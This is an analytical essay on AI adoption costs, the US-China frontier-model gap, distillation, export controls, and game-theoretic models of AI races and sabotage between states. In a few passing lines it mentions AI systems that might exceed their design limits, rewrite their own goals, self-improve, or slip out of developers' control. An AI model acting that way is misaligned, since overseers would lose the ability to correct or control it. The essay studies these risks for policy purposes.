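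Technology may be the smaller part of the cost of adoption. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes the large business systems that companies installed in the 1990s to run their accounts, stock and orders. Hardware and software made up about a fifth of the typical $20 million cost, and much of the rest went to consultants who redesigned the work and trained the staff. AI seems to need similar effort. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about a quarter of the tasks that AI had created involved fitting it into the workplace, and another third involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

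The table changes one assumption in the example. The price of the technology still halves in a year, but the cost of reorganising stays the same.

| Technology's share of the $1 million | Cost next year | Saving from waiting, in today's money | Better choice, if lateness does no lasting harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $500,000 | $545,000 | Wait, by $245,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $318,000 | Wait, by $18,000 |
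| 20% | $900,000 | $182,000 | Adopt now, by $118,000 |
| None | $1,000,000 | $91,000 | Adopt now, by $209,000 |

If technology is only a fifth of the cost of adopting, as it was in the 1990s, the firm should adopt now even if it would face no penalty for being late. An executive who considers only the falling price of models will wait too long.

However, waiting can also cut the cost of reorganisation if the late firm learns from early adopters' mistakes. Suppose an early adopter goes through a J-curve, losing $200,000 in the first year, breaking even in the second and gaining $300,000 a year after that. A firm that adopts one year later copies what worked and gains $300,000 a year from the start. The late firm is $200,000 better off in the first year and $300,000 better off in the second, and the two firms earn the same after that. The late firm's total advantage is about $473,000 in today's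 money, before any saving on price.

But if the late firm has to go through the same dip, waiting costs it about $230,000. The value of waiting depends at least as much on whether the firm can skip the dip as on how prices change.

Some evidence suggests that others can gain without suffering the dip, but it covers only factories within the same company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories that did not use AI were about 40% more productive per worker if they belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so it is equally doubtful. Rivals also don't share what they learn as freely as sister factories do. A late firm can hire a competitor's engineers and read about its failures, but it may have to learn for itself which of its habits to keep.

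A small trial is often better than adopting or waiting. A firm that spends $50,000 to test AI in one office can find out whether the $300,000 is realistic, and it loses little if it isn't. A trial works less well when the benefit appears only after the whole firm has reorganised.

### Klarna and Borders

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known example of a company that adopted AI too quickly. In February 2024 it said an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people for customer service again. McElheran and colleagues cite Klarna as a company that had to reverse its use of AI because of unexpected problems.

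Klarna never published what the episode cost. It kept the assistant for simpler questions. The mistake was fairly easy to correct because a company can hire more human agents within months. Other hasty decisions are harder to undo. A firm that replaces its experienced engineers may find that they have taken other jobs and nobody remaining understands the old system. According to Help Net Security, Gartner warns that pressure from rivals can lead companies to commit money before they know what a project can deliver, and that failed projects take staff and money away from other work.

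It is hard to find an established company that critics and supporters of AI agree was ruined by adopting it late. There may be few such companies, or it may be too soon to tell. An older example, from the internet, is Borders, which in 2001 was one of the two largest bookshop chains in the United States. That year it handed its online sales to Amazon, and it opened its own online shop only in 2008. By then many of its customers were used to buying from Amazon, and in 2011 Borders went bankrupt and closed its last 399 shops. Its main rival, Barnes & Noble, had started selling online in 1997 and survived.

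Borders failed partly because of its late start online, but it also had large debts and had given a lot of space to CDs just as people stopped buying them. The late start still did lasting harm. Good web software was cheaper in 2008 than in 2001, but Borders could not buy back the customers it had spent seven years sending to a competitor.

Most local businesses are safer than Borders was. But a travel agent who adopts AI late could lose customers as Borders did, if travellers get used to booking through a rival's AI assistant.

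### What longer records could settle

Researchers could test whether early leads last by grouping firms by the year they adopted AI and following every group for about ten years, including firms that close. Suppose firms that adopted in 2024 are 4% more productive than firms that adopt in 2028. If the difference has vanished by 2034, the late firms lost some income but caught up. If it is still 4% or has grown, adopting early brought a lasting advantage. Today's studies mostly compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, so they can't show whether late adopters catch up.

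Some of the necessary data is still being collected or could be obtained later. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year. Danish financial records for the years after 2022 would show whether employers kept the gains that did not reach their workers' pay. Later Census data could show how many of the American factories that lost productivity regained it, and how long that took.

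Even with ten years of such records, researchers could not tell how much of the adopters' lead came from higher productivity and how much came from taking business from rivals. If adopters end up 4% ahead of non-adopters, they may have become 4% more productive, or they may have become 2% more productive and taken another 2% from their rivals. Higher productivity would benefit the whole country, while taking business from rivals would only move money between firms. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare whole industries or regions and check whether those with more early adopters grew faster in total.

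Firms that adopted AI in 2017 may also be a poor guide to those that adopt it in 2027. Each new model makes some of an early adopter's experience obsolete. But if the main skill is knowing how to reorganise, early adopters may get better at it each time they do it.

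## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China would take the lead. Doug Burgum, Trump's interior secretary, said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

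Chinese companies owe some of their present speed to American models and chips, so they probably would not keep it if American companies slowed down. This weakens the objection, which assumes that Chinese companies would move just as fast whatever American companies did.

### How far behind China is

When people say China is six months behind, they usually mean that its best models can do what American models could do six months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. China may take more or less than six months to reach today's frontier, and nobody can measure that time yet.

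On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In Epoch AI's data through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the same index. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap for leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

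A Chinese model can look nearly level with the best American ones for a few weeks, until the next American releases. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, claimed that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of general ability in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American and British government evaluators concluded that it was about six months behind in hacking ability, as Chris McGuire explained at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

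The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could reach nine months. At the time, the best public American model scored 65 on the same index and the best Chinese one scored 47.

One popular figure makes the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. The American model had a rating of 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between the two matters, so the percentage means very little. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink it without changing either model. The difference of 39 points implies that voters prefer the American model about 56%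 of the time. They preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, by the same margin, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although GPT-5 mini is clearly weaker on some harder tests.

Most estimates of America's lead over China date models from their public release, which probably makes the lead look too short. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, adds two months to account for this. That would make the true gap about nine months, though the two months are a personal estimate.

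### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader and so face less wind. They can train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American researchers have already shown to work. They can also buy specialised training data a few months later, for much less than the first customers paid. Espionage may also help them.

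Distillation is the best documented of these advantages. American companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from the ones that work. This takes a huge amount of computing, but a follower can instead collect the successful answers and train its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

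The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate the benefit. According to ChinaTalk's account of its work, leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how much extra computing power has improved models in the past, IFP thinks this advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch measures.

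A 16-to-1 ratio in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a quarter of the 13 months, or 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin. It comes partly from experiments in which researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and Epoch found that the benefit varied enormously between tests. Epoch guesses that distillation lets developers get several times as much out of the same computing power, which is consistent with IFP's figure. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more doubtful, and calls the likely impact of the distillation that Anthropic detected very mixed. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese technology, told a House committee that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress,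 because its researchers also make real innovations.

ChinaTalk's estimates also don't quite fit together. If America's computing power alone should give it a 13-month lead, but the true gap is nine months, then all forms of copying together recover only four months. ChinaTalk suspects they recover more than 6.5. Either America's other advantages add to its lead, or one of the estimates is wrong.

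### How much time America could buy

If American companies gave up half their computing power for AI development, they would lose one doubling, and their next models would arrive 3.25 months later. How much of their lead they would lose depends on whether the benefit of copying stays at 6.5 months until the follower catches up or shrinks as the gap does. It could shrink because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead.

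| Computing power American companies keep | Ratio to China | Lead from computing alone | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

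ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. That seems right for a modest restriction. Each month of delay would shorten the lead by between half a month and a month, so China would draw level after America had delayed by 6.5 to 13 months. Amodei wants one or two extra years for safety work. If America acted alone, it could perhaps take one year and stay ahead, though with almost no lead left at the end. China would overtake it during a second year.

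The calculation depends on several other assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| America has 16 times as much computing power | At ten to one, computing alone gives a lead of about 11 months |
| Each doubling is worth 3.25 months | At two months, computing alone gives a lead of eight months, and giving up half costs two |
| The cut happens once | If American computing power then stops growing while China's doubles every year, America loses another 3.25 months of lead each year |
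| Every leading American company obeys | A company that ignores the limit keeps the lead, but nobody gets the extra time for safety work |
| AI does little of the research itself | A small difference in speed can become a large difference in capability |

The two-month figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Its central estimate is a halving every two months, but averaging the same data differently gives 2.9 months. Some of the models in the data were probably trained on other models' outputs, so both figures may partly reflect this distillation.

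### Building more slowly or releasing later

A company can also keep developing models at full speed but wait longer before selling them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead and perhaps lengthen it, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The true lead is nine months, but an outsider who looks only at release dates sees seven. Now suppose the American company waits until September to release the model. The Chinese company can't copy it before then, so it has to rely on its own computing power and doesn't match the model until the following February. The true lead has grown to 13 months, but the gap between release dates has shrunk to five, so newspapers would probably report that China was catching up.

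In practice the gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies could keep learning from older American models and published research. American companies would also lose sales while they waited. In ChinaTalk's view, much of that money wouldn't go to Chinese companies, but some customers might switch to a free Chinese model that was good enough.

Releasing a model later gives testers more time before the public can misuse it. But the delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so it gives little protection against loss of control there. For example, it probably would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. A government worried mainly about terrorists could therefore require later release without giving up much of the American lead. If it were worried mainly about loss of control, it would have to slow development itself, which would give up more of the lead.

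### How China could still overtake

The strongest reason to doubt these estimates is that China may get more computing power than they allow for. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists smuggled chips, rented foreign hardware and Chinese-made chips as ways to close the gap. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, official estimates of China's computing power could be too low, because smugglers don't report their sales.

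China could also pool its chips. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which one Chinese national project has 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. That would give the American company a lead of only two to three months from computing power alone. But the scenario assumes China has 15% of the world's total, and IFP's ratio suggests it has much less. If America has 16 times as much computing power as China, and its largest company has a quarter of the American total, that company would have four times as much as a project using every Chinese chip. That would give it a 6.5-month lead.

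China could end America's lead at once by stealing a model, though it would still need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026), of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, describes distillation, theft and sabotage as one coordinated campaign and expects China to try to overtake America by 2030. If America slowed down without protecting its models better, thieves would have longer to steal each model before a newer one replaced it.

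Chinese researchers might also find a better way to train models. DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention, which models use to relate words to one another, shows that they can. Epoch doubts this would be enough. Companies with more computing power can test more ideas, and American companies can copy Chinese discoveries, especially published ones. But breakthroughs are hard to predict, and one that a Chinese company kept secret could matter a great deal.

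Self-improving AI is a bigger problem. Suppose AI doubles the speed of AI research, and America bans its companies from using it that way while China doesn't. A lead of seven months' ordinary progress would then disappear in seven months, and China would pull ahead. Amodei's proposed speed limit would give up much less of the lead, since it would only delay such research by a few months. Automated research also needs computing power, so it may help American companies more than Chinese ones as long as both are allowed to use it.

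America's lead is short compared with the uncertainty about it. The British estimate puts it at four to seven months. That three-month range is about as large as the lead America would have left after giving up half its computing power. If officials were wrong by one doubling of computing power, the whole lead could be gone, and they might find out only when a Chinese company released a better model. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins, calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

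A slowdown that officials can end quickly is less dangerous than one that stops companies from building data centres. If America limited the use of its AI chips and then found that China had caught up, it would still have the chips. It could lift the limit and would probably regain the lead, unless China's AI had already improved itself so much that America could not catch up.

### A lead that never feels large enough

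Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks better measurements won't end the argument. Several people in Washington told her that America should restrict China more so that America could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

She blames this partly on a habit of confusing frontier capability with things China is strong at, such as talent. China trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. The 87 had already chosen America, though, so the figure doesn't show how many new graduates now stay in China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that more and more of them do.

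China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for missing chips. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. Qian disputes the idea that China's surveillance system will give it better training data, arguing that Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and that recent progress depends more on specialised training material, which China's industry is well behind in producing.

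She also argues that even if China is better at selling AI, giving it away or putting it into factories, its researchers wouldn't necessarily overtake America's during a slowdown. Competition from China's factories may still be a good reason to worry, but slowing frontier development wouldn't stop American factories from using existing models.

Qian is right that officials should say how long a lead they need. They could calculate it by adding a margin for error to the number of months they would lose by slowing down. If America would lose three months and the estimate of its lead could be wrong by three, it would need a lead of at least six months, which it seems to have. Her argument doesn't prove that this is enough, because someone who expects rapid self-improvement would want a much larger margin, which may not be possible to get. Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek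 have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* that the think tank CSIS judged it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two.

### Buying time with chips

Export controls are America's main way to lengthen its lead. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In December 2024 Washington also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that America now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

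China makes up some of the difference with American chips. Its companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just below the legal limits. They also rent banned chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so they could train a model on rented machines there and bring it home.

American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. If China lost all of that, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from 16:1 to 48:1. By IFP's method, this would add about five months to the American lead, which is more than America would lose by giving up half its own computing power. China would not lose the computing power all at once, because chips already there would keep working.

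In the autumn of 2026, Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and on 16 November it announced further restrictions on chip sales, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed new models because it lacked chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had chips to spare. Enforcement had worked before, when Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips.

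Critics say the controls push China to build its own industry. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (February 2025), Graylin and Triolo argued that the controls had sped up Chinese innovation and that the gap between the two countries' best models had effectively closed. The claim about the gap now looks wrong, but the claim about innovation has more support. When Washington approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

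But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and that industry is still far behind. Huawei's next AI chip will do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations a second as Nvidia's. Epoch thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about later years. The controls may therefore hold China back for now and make it a stronger competitor in the 2030s. That could suit people who want to use the next few years for safety work, but not those who expect the rivalry to last for decades.

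Some people who want America to race have opposed the export controls. Sacks, the former White House adviser, said "every month counts" against China, yet he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia's chief executive argues that such sales keep Chinese programmers dependent on American technology, but by IFP's method the sales also shorten the American lead.

### What China says about slowing down

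Chinese commentators mostly regard the American calls for caution as an attempt to hold China back. Their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei called for tighter chip controls on China as well as a slower pace in his September essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that month that companies that find it harder to stay ahead naturally want everybody else to slow down. He predicted that none of them would slow down themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported delays, although outsiders can't fully check these reports.

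Advisers closer to the Chinese government were more specific at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over a single worry, according to The Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

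Both left some room for agreement. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what worries Amodei about self-improving AI. Gong wants to require companies to report accidents, as airlines do. Their moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned, much as American safety researchers do, that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

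The American and Chinese governments formally have a forum for discussing this. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The dialogue's current status is unclear, and Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the senior officials who might have followed it up, do not appear to have met about it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong suggests the governments begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

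Distillation is a source of friction between the United States and China. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of it could amount to theft. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Bessent has threatened sanctions. An agreement on pace would be much harder to reach than one on reporting accidents, because each side would need to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

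### A test already under way

The best evidence on China's dependence on American models may come from America's efforts to stop distillation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for companies that were copying them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data those companies collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts and IFP is right, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13 as Chinese companies run out of fresh material. If the gap stays near seven months, most of China's progress is its own and a slowdown would hurt America more than ChinaTalk expects.

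This test has two problems. First, Chinese companies may get round the new defences, for example by buying access from resellers, and programmers can still see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, even if they can't see its reasoning. Second, Washington tightened its chip rules at about the same time, so a wider gap could be due to either the defences or the chip rules.

In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff not to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he argued copying could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to take ByteDance past the leaders. He has acknowledged that ByteDance is falling behind as a result. If it falls further behind Chinese companies that still distil, that would suggest distillation matters a lot. ByteDance is richer than most of them and has more data from its own users,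 so this comparison probably understates how much a small company depends on copying.

ByteDance's decision also complicates the case for cutting Chinese companies off from American models. As long as Chinese companies depend on those models, they would probably slow down when American companies do. If they learn to manage without them, America may have a longer lead for a while, but a slowdown by American companies would no longer do much to slow them.

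In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said China would have a model as good as Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in April, so if he is right, the gap for that model would be about eight months. Evaluators could learn more from such comparisons if they knew when each company finished training its model and when it released it, and if they used test questions that neither company had seen.

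## Does racing make disaster more likely?

A lead in AI is worth less if rushing to keep it makes a disaster more likely. Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models of races to study this danger. Most of these models assume that a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They can show how much danger follows from that assumption and when competitors would be careful anyway, but because they start from it, they can't prove that racing is dangerous.

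### Why each competitor takes too much risk

Suppose a disaster would destroy three AI companies worth $300 billion each. One of them can release a model three months early, which would bring it an extra $5 billion but raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The added risk costs that company $3 billion on average, so it goes ahead, even though the risk costs the three companies $9 billion in total. If all three release early, each faces about $9 billion of extra risk, and most of the $5 billion gain disappears because nobody is ahead any longer. All three end up worse off, even though releasing early made sense for each company individually.

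Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, if the laboratories race, the advance takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that sets the best pace for the three together, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%.

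In this model, a laboratory delays another month only if doing so removes enough danger. Under the common rule, a 0.25% cut in the accumulated hazard makes up for receiving the profits a month later, but a racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3%. It bears only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5% comes from the fear of losing the market to a rival.

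Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than predicting them, then sets the reward for arriving early at whatever level makes the laboratories race that fast. The exercise mainly shows that shared risk alone would not explain such a fast race, and that the competitors must also expect a large prize for being first.

### How much safety a leader can afford

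The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older and simpler. Several teams each have some level of ability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise it causes a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

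Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, it succeeds with probability *s*, and letting it win is worth 0.5*s* to the second team. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − 0.2, which makes its own chance of success just under *s* − 0.2. It therefore holds back as long as 0.5*s* is at least *s* − 0.2, or *s* is at most 0.4. The leader chooses 0.4 because the second team would undercut any higher level, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

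For any lead Δ and enmity *e*, the second team holds back if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by its rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. Armstrong and his co-authors give this formula. With the same lead of 0.2 but an enmity of only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.2 | If enmity is 0.5 | If enmity is 1 |
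| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | None | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | None | None | 50% |

The second team never wins in this version of the model. The second team makes the race dangerous only because the leader has to guard against losing to it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider more teams, and teams that know less about each other. The next table shows what their formulas give when teams' abilities vary at random between 0 and 2. Dropping every precaution would help a team as much as one extra point of ability, which is half the gap between the best and worst possible teams.

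| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | None | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | None | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely here when teams don't know where they stand in the race. Such a team gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut would change who wins only if two teams happened to be almost equal in ability. But a leader that can see a rival just behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead.

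More teams usually mean more danger. In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. But in the older model, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five when ability varies between 0 and 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

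The formula assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. If a failure instead hurt only the team that caused it, and the loser got 0.5 whether the winner succeeded or failed, a second team trailing by 0.2 would hold back until the leader's safety passed 0.7. The chance of failure would then be 30% rather than 60%. Competition should therefore do less harm where accidents mostly hurt the company responsible, as with a chatbot that insults customers, than where they could hurt everyone.

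### When rivals take more care

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research also involves luck, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it through a number called decisiveness. If decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time. If it is 10, the same state wins 88% of the time. When decisiveness is very low, states take every precaution, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances. When it is extremely high, the results match those of the Armstrong model, including safety equal to the lead divided by enmity.

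Luck also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's ability may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that it is safer for states to know each other's ability than not to, unless a small lead almost always wins the race.

The atomic bomb has been used to illustrate decisiveness, the extent to which effort determines who wins a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries published their findings on nuclear fission. As a bomb looked more achievable, the Americans began to hide theirs. The example is imperfect, since publishing bomb research isn't really a safety measure, but it fits the idea that people race harder once they think effort will decide the winner.

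The danger of racing depends partly on whether early leads last. If competitors who fall behind can catch up, being first is worth less and each has less reason to take risks. Persuading a government that whoever wins AI wins everything will make it more willing to take risks, even if the claim is false.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If enmity is low enough, both sides wait until they have mastered the technology, and the race causes no disaster. But a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a version it barely understands. If it caught up, it could compete with a safer version, so a close race can be less dangerous than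 an uneven one.

That complicates the case for a long American lead. Under the Armstrong formula, a longer lead lets America be more careful. But it could also make China more reckless, if China is very hostile and still capable enough to win by taking risks. A lead so long that China stopped trying would be safe in both models, but nobody knows how long that lead would have to be.

Safety research can backfire in the same way. Suppose two armies refuse to use a weapon because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If engineers cut that chance to 10% and one army then decides to use the weapon, the risk rises from zero to 10%. Gan finds a milder effect. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the laboratories would also put more into research, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%.

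Companies compete with each other repeatedly, which gives them another reason for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, they race forever. If it is high enough, they can't keep racing, because it would do them too much harm. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can't respond to cheating that it can't see. This argument for openness is stronger than the Armstrong model's argument against it, since real companies have time to respond.

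Amodei thinks competition can even improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. If safety attracts staff and customers, it raises a team's score instead of lowering it, and the models above no longer apply.

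This probably works for measures that recruits can see and that take little time. For example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. A year's delay is much harder for a rival to copy. thezvi also objects that by staying near the front to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

### People who fall behind

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

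Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

The result is less firm than the paper's title suggests. The effect of an opponent's last move appeared in every version of the analysis, but the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The researchers had not planned either test in advance. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would endanger everyone to win.

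### Sabotage and war

A race could also end in disaster before anyone builds superintelligence, if a government that fears permanent defeat attacks first.

Many people who want America to race believe that a much stronger country is safer because nobody dares to fight it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this belief, traces it to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. But Organski also thought that war was most likely when a challenger was catching up with the leading power. His theory gives some reason to think that a large, settled lead is safe, but much less reason to think so of a lead of several months.

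In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. The rivals would begin with spying and hacking, and might eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging states from trying. To reduce the risk that sabotage would lead to a wider war, they suggest that governments agree on which attacks would count as escalation and build data centres far from cities.

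Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the American research institute RAND, criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons. They pointed out that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens, while this plan depends on attacking first. The plan also requires governments to judge from outside how close a secret project is to success. They may start a war over an ordinary model if they strike too early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

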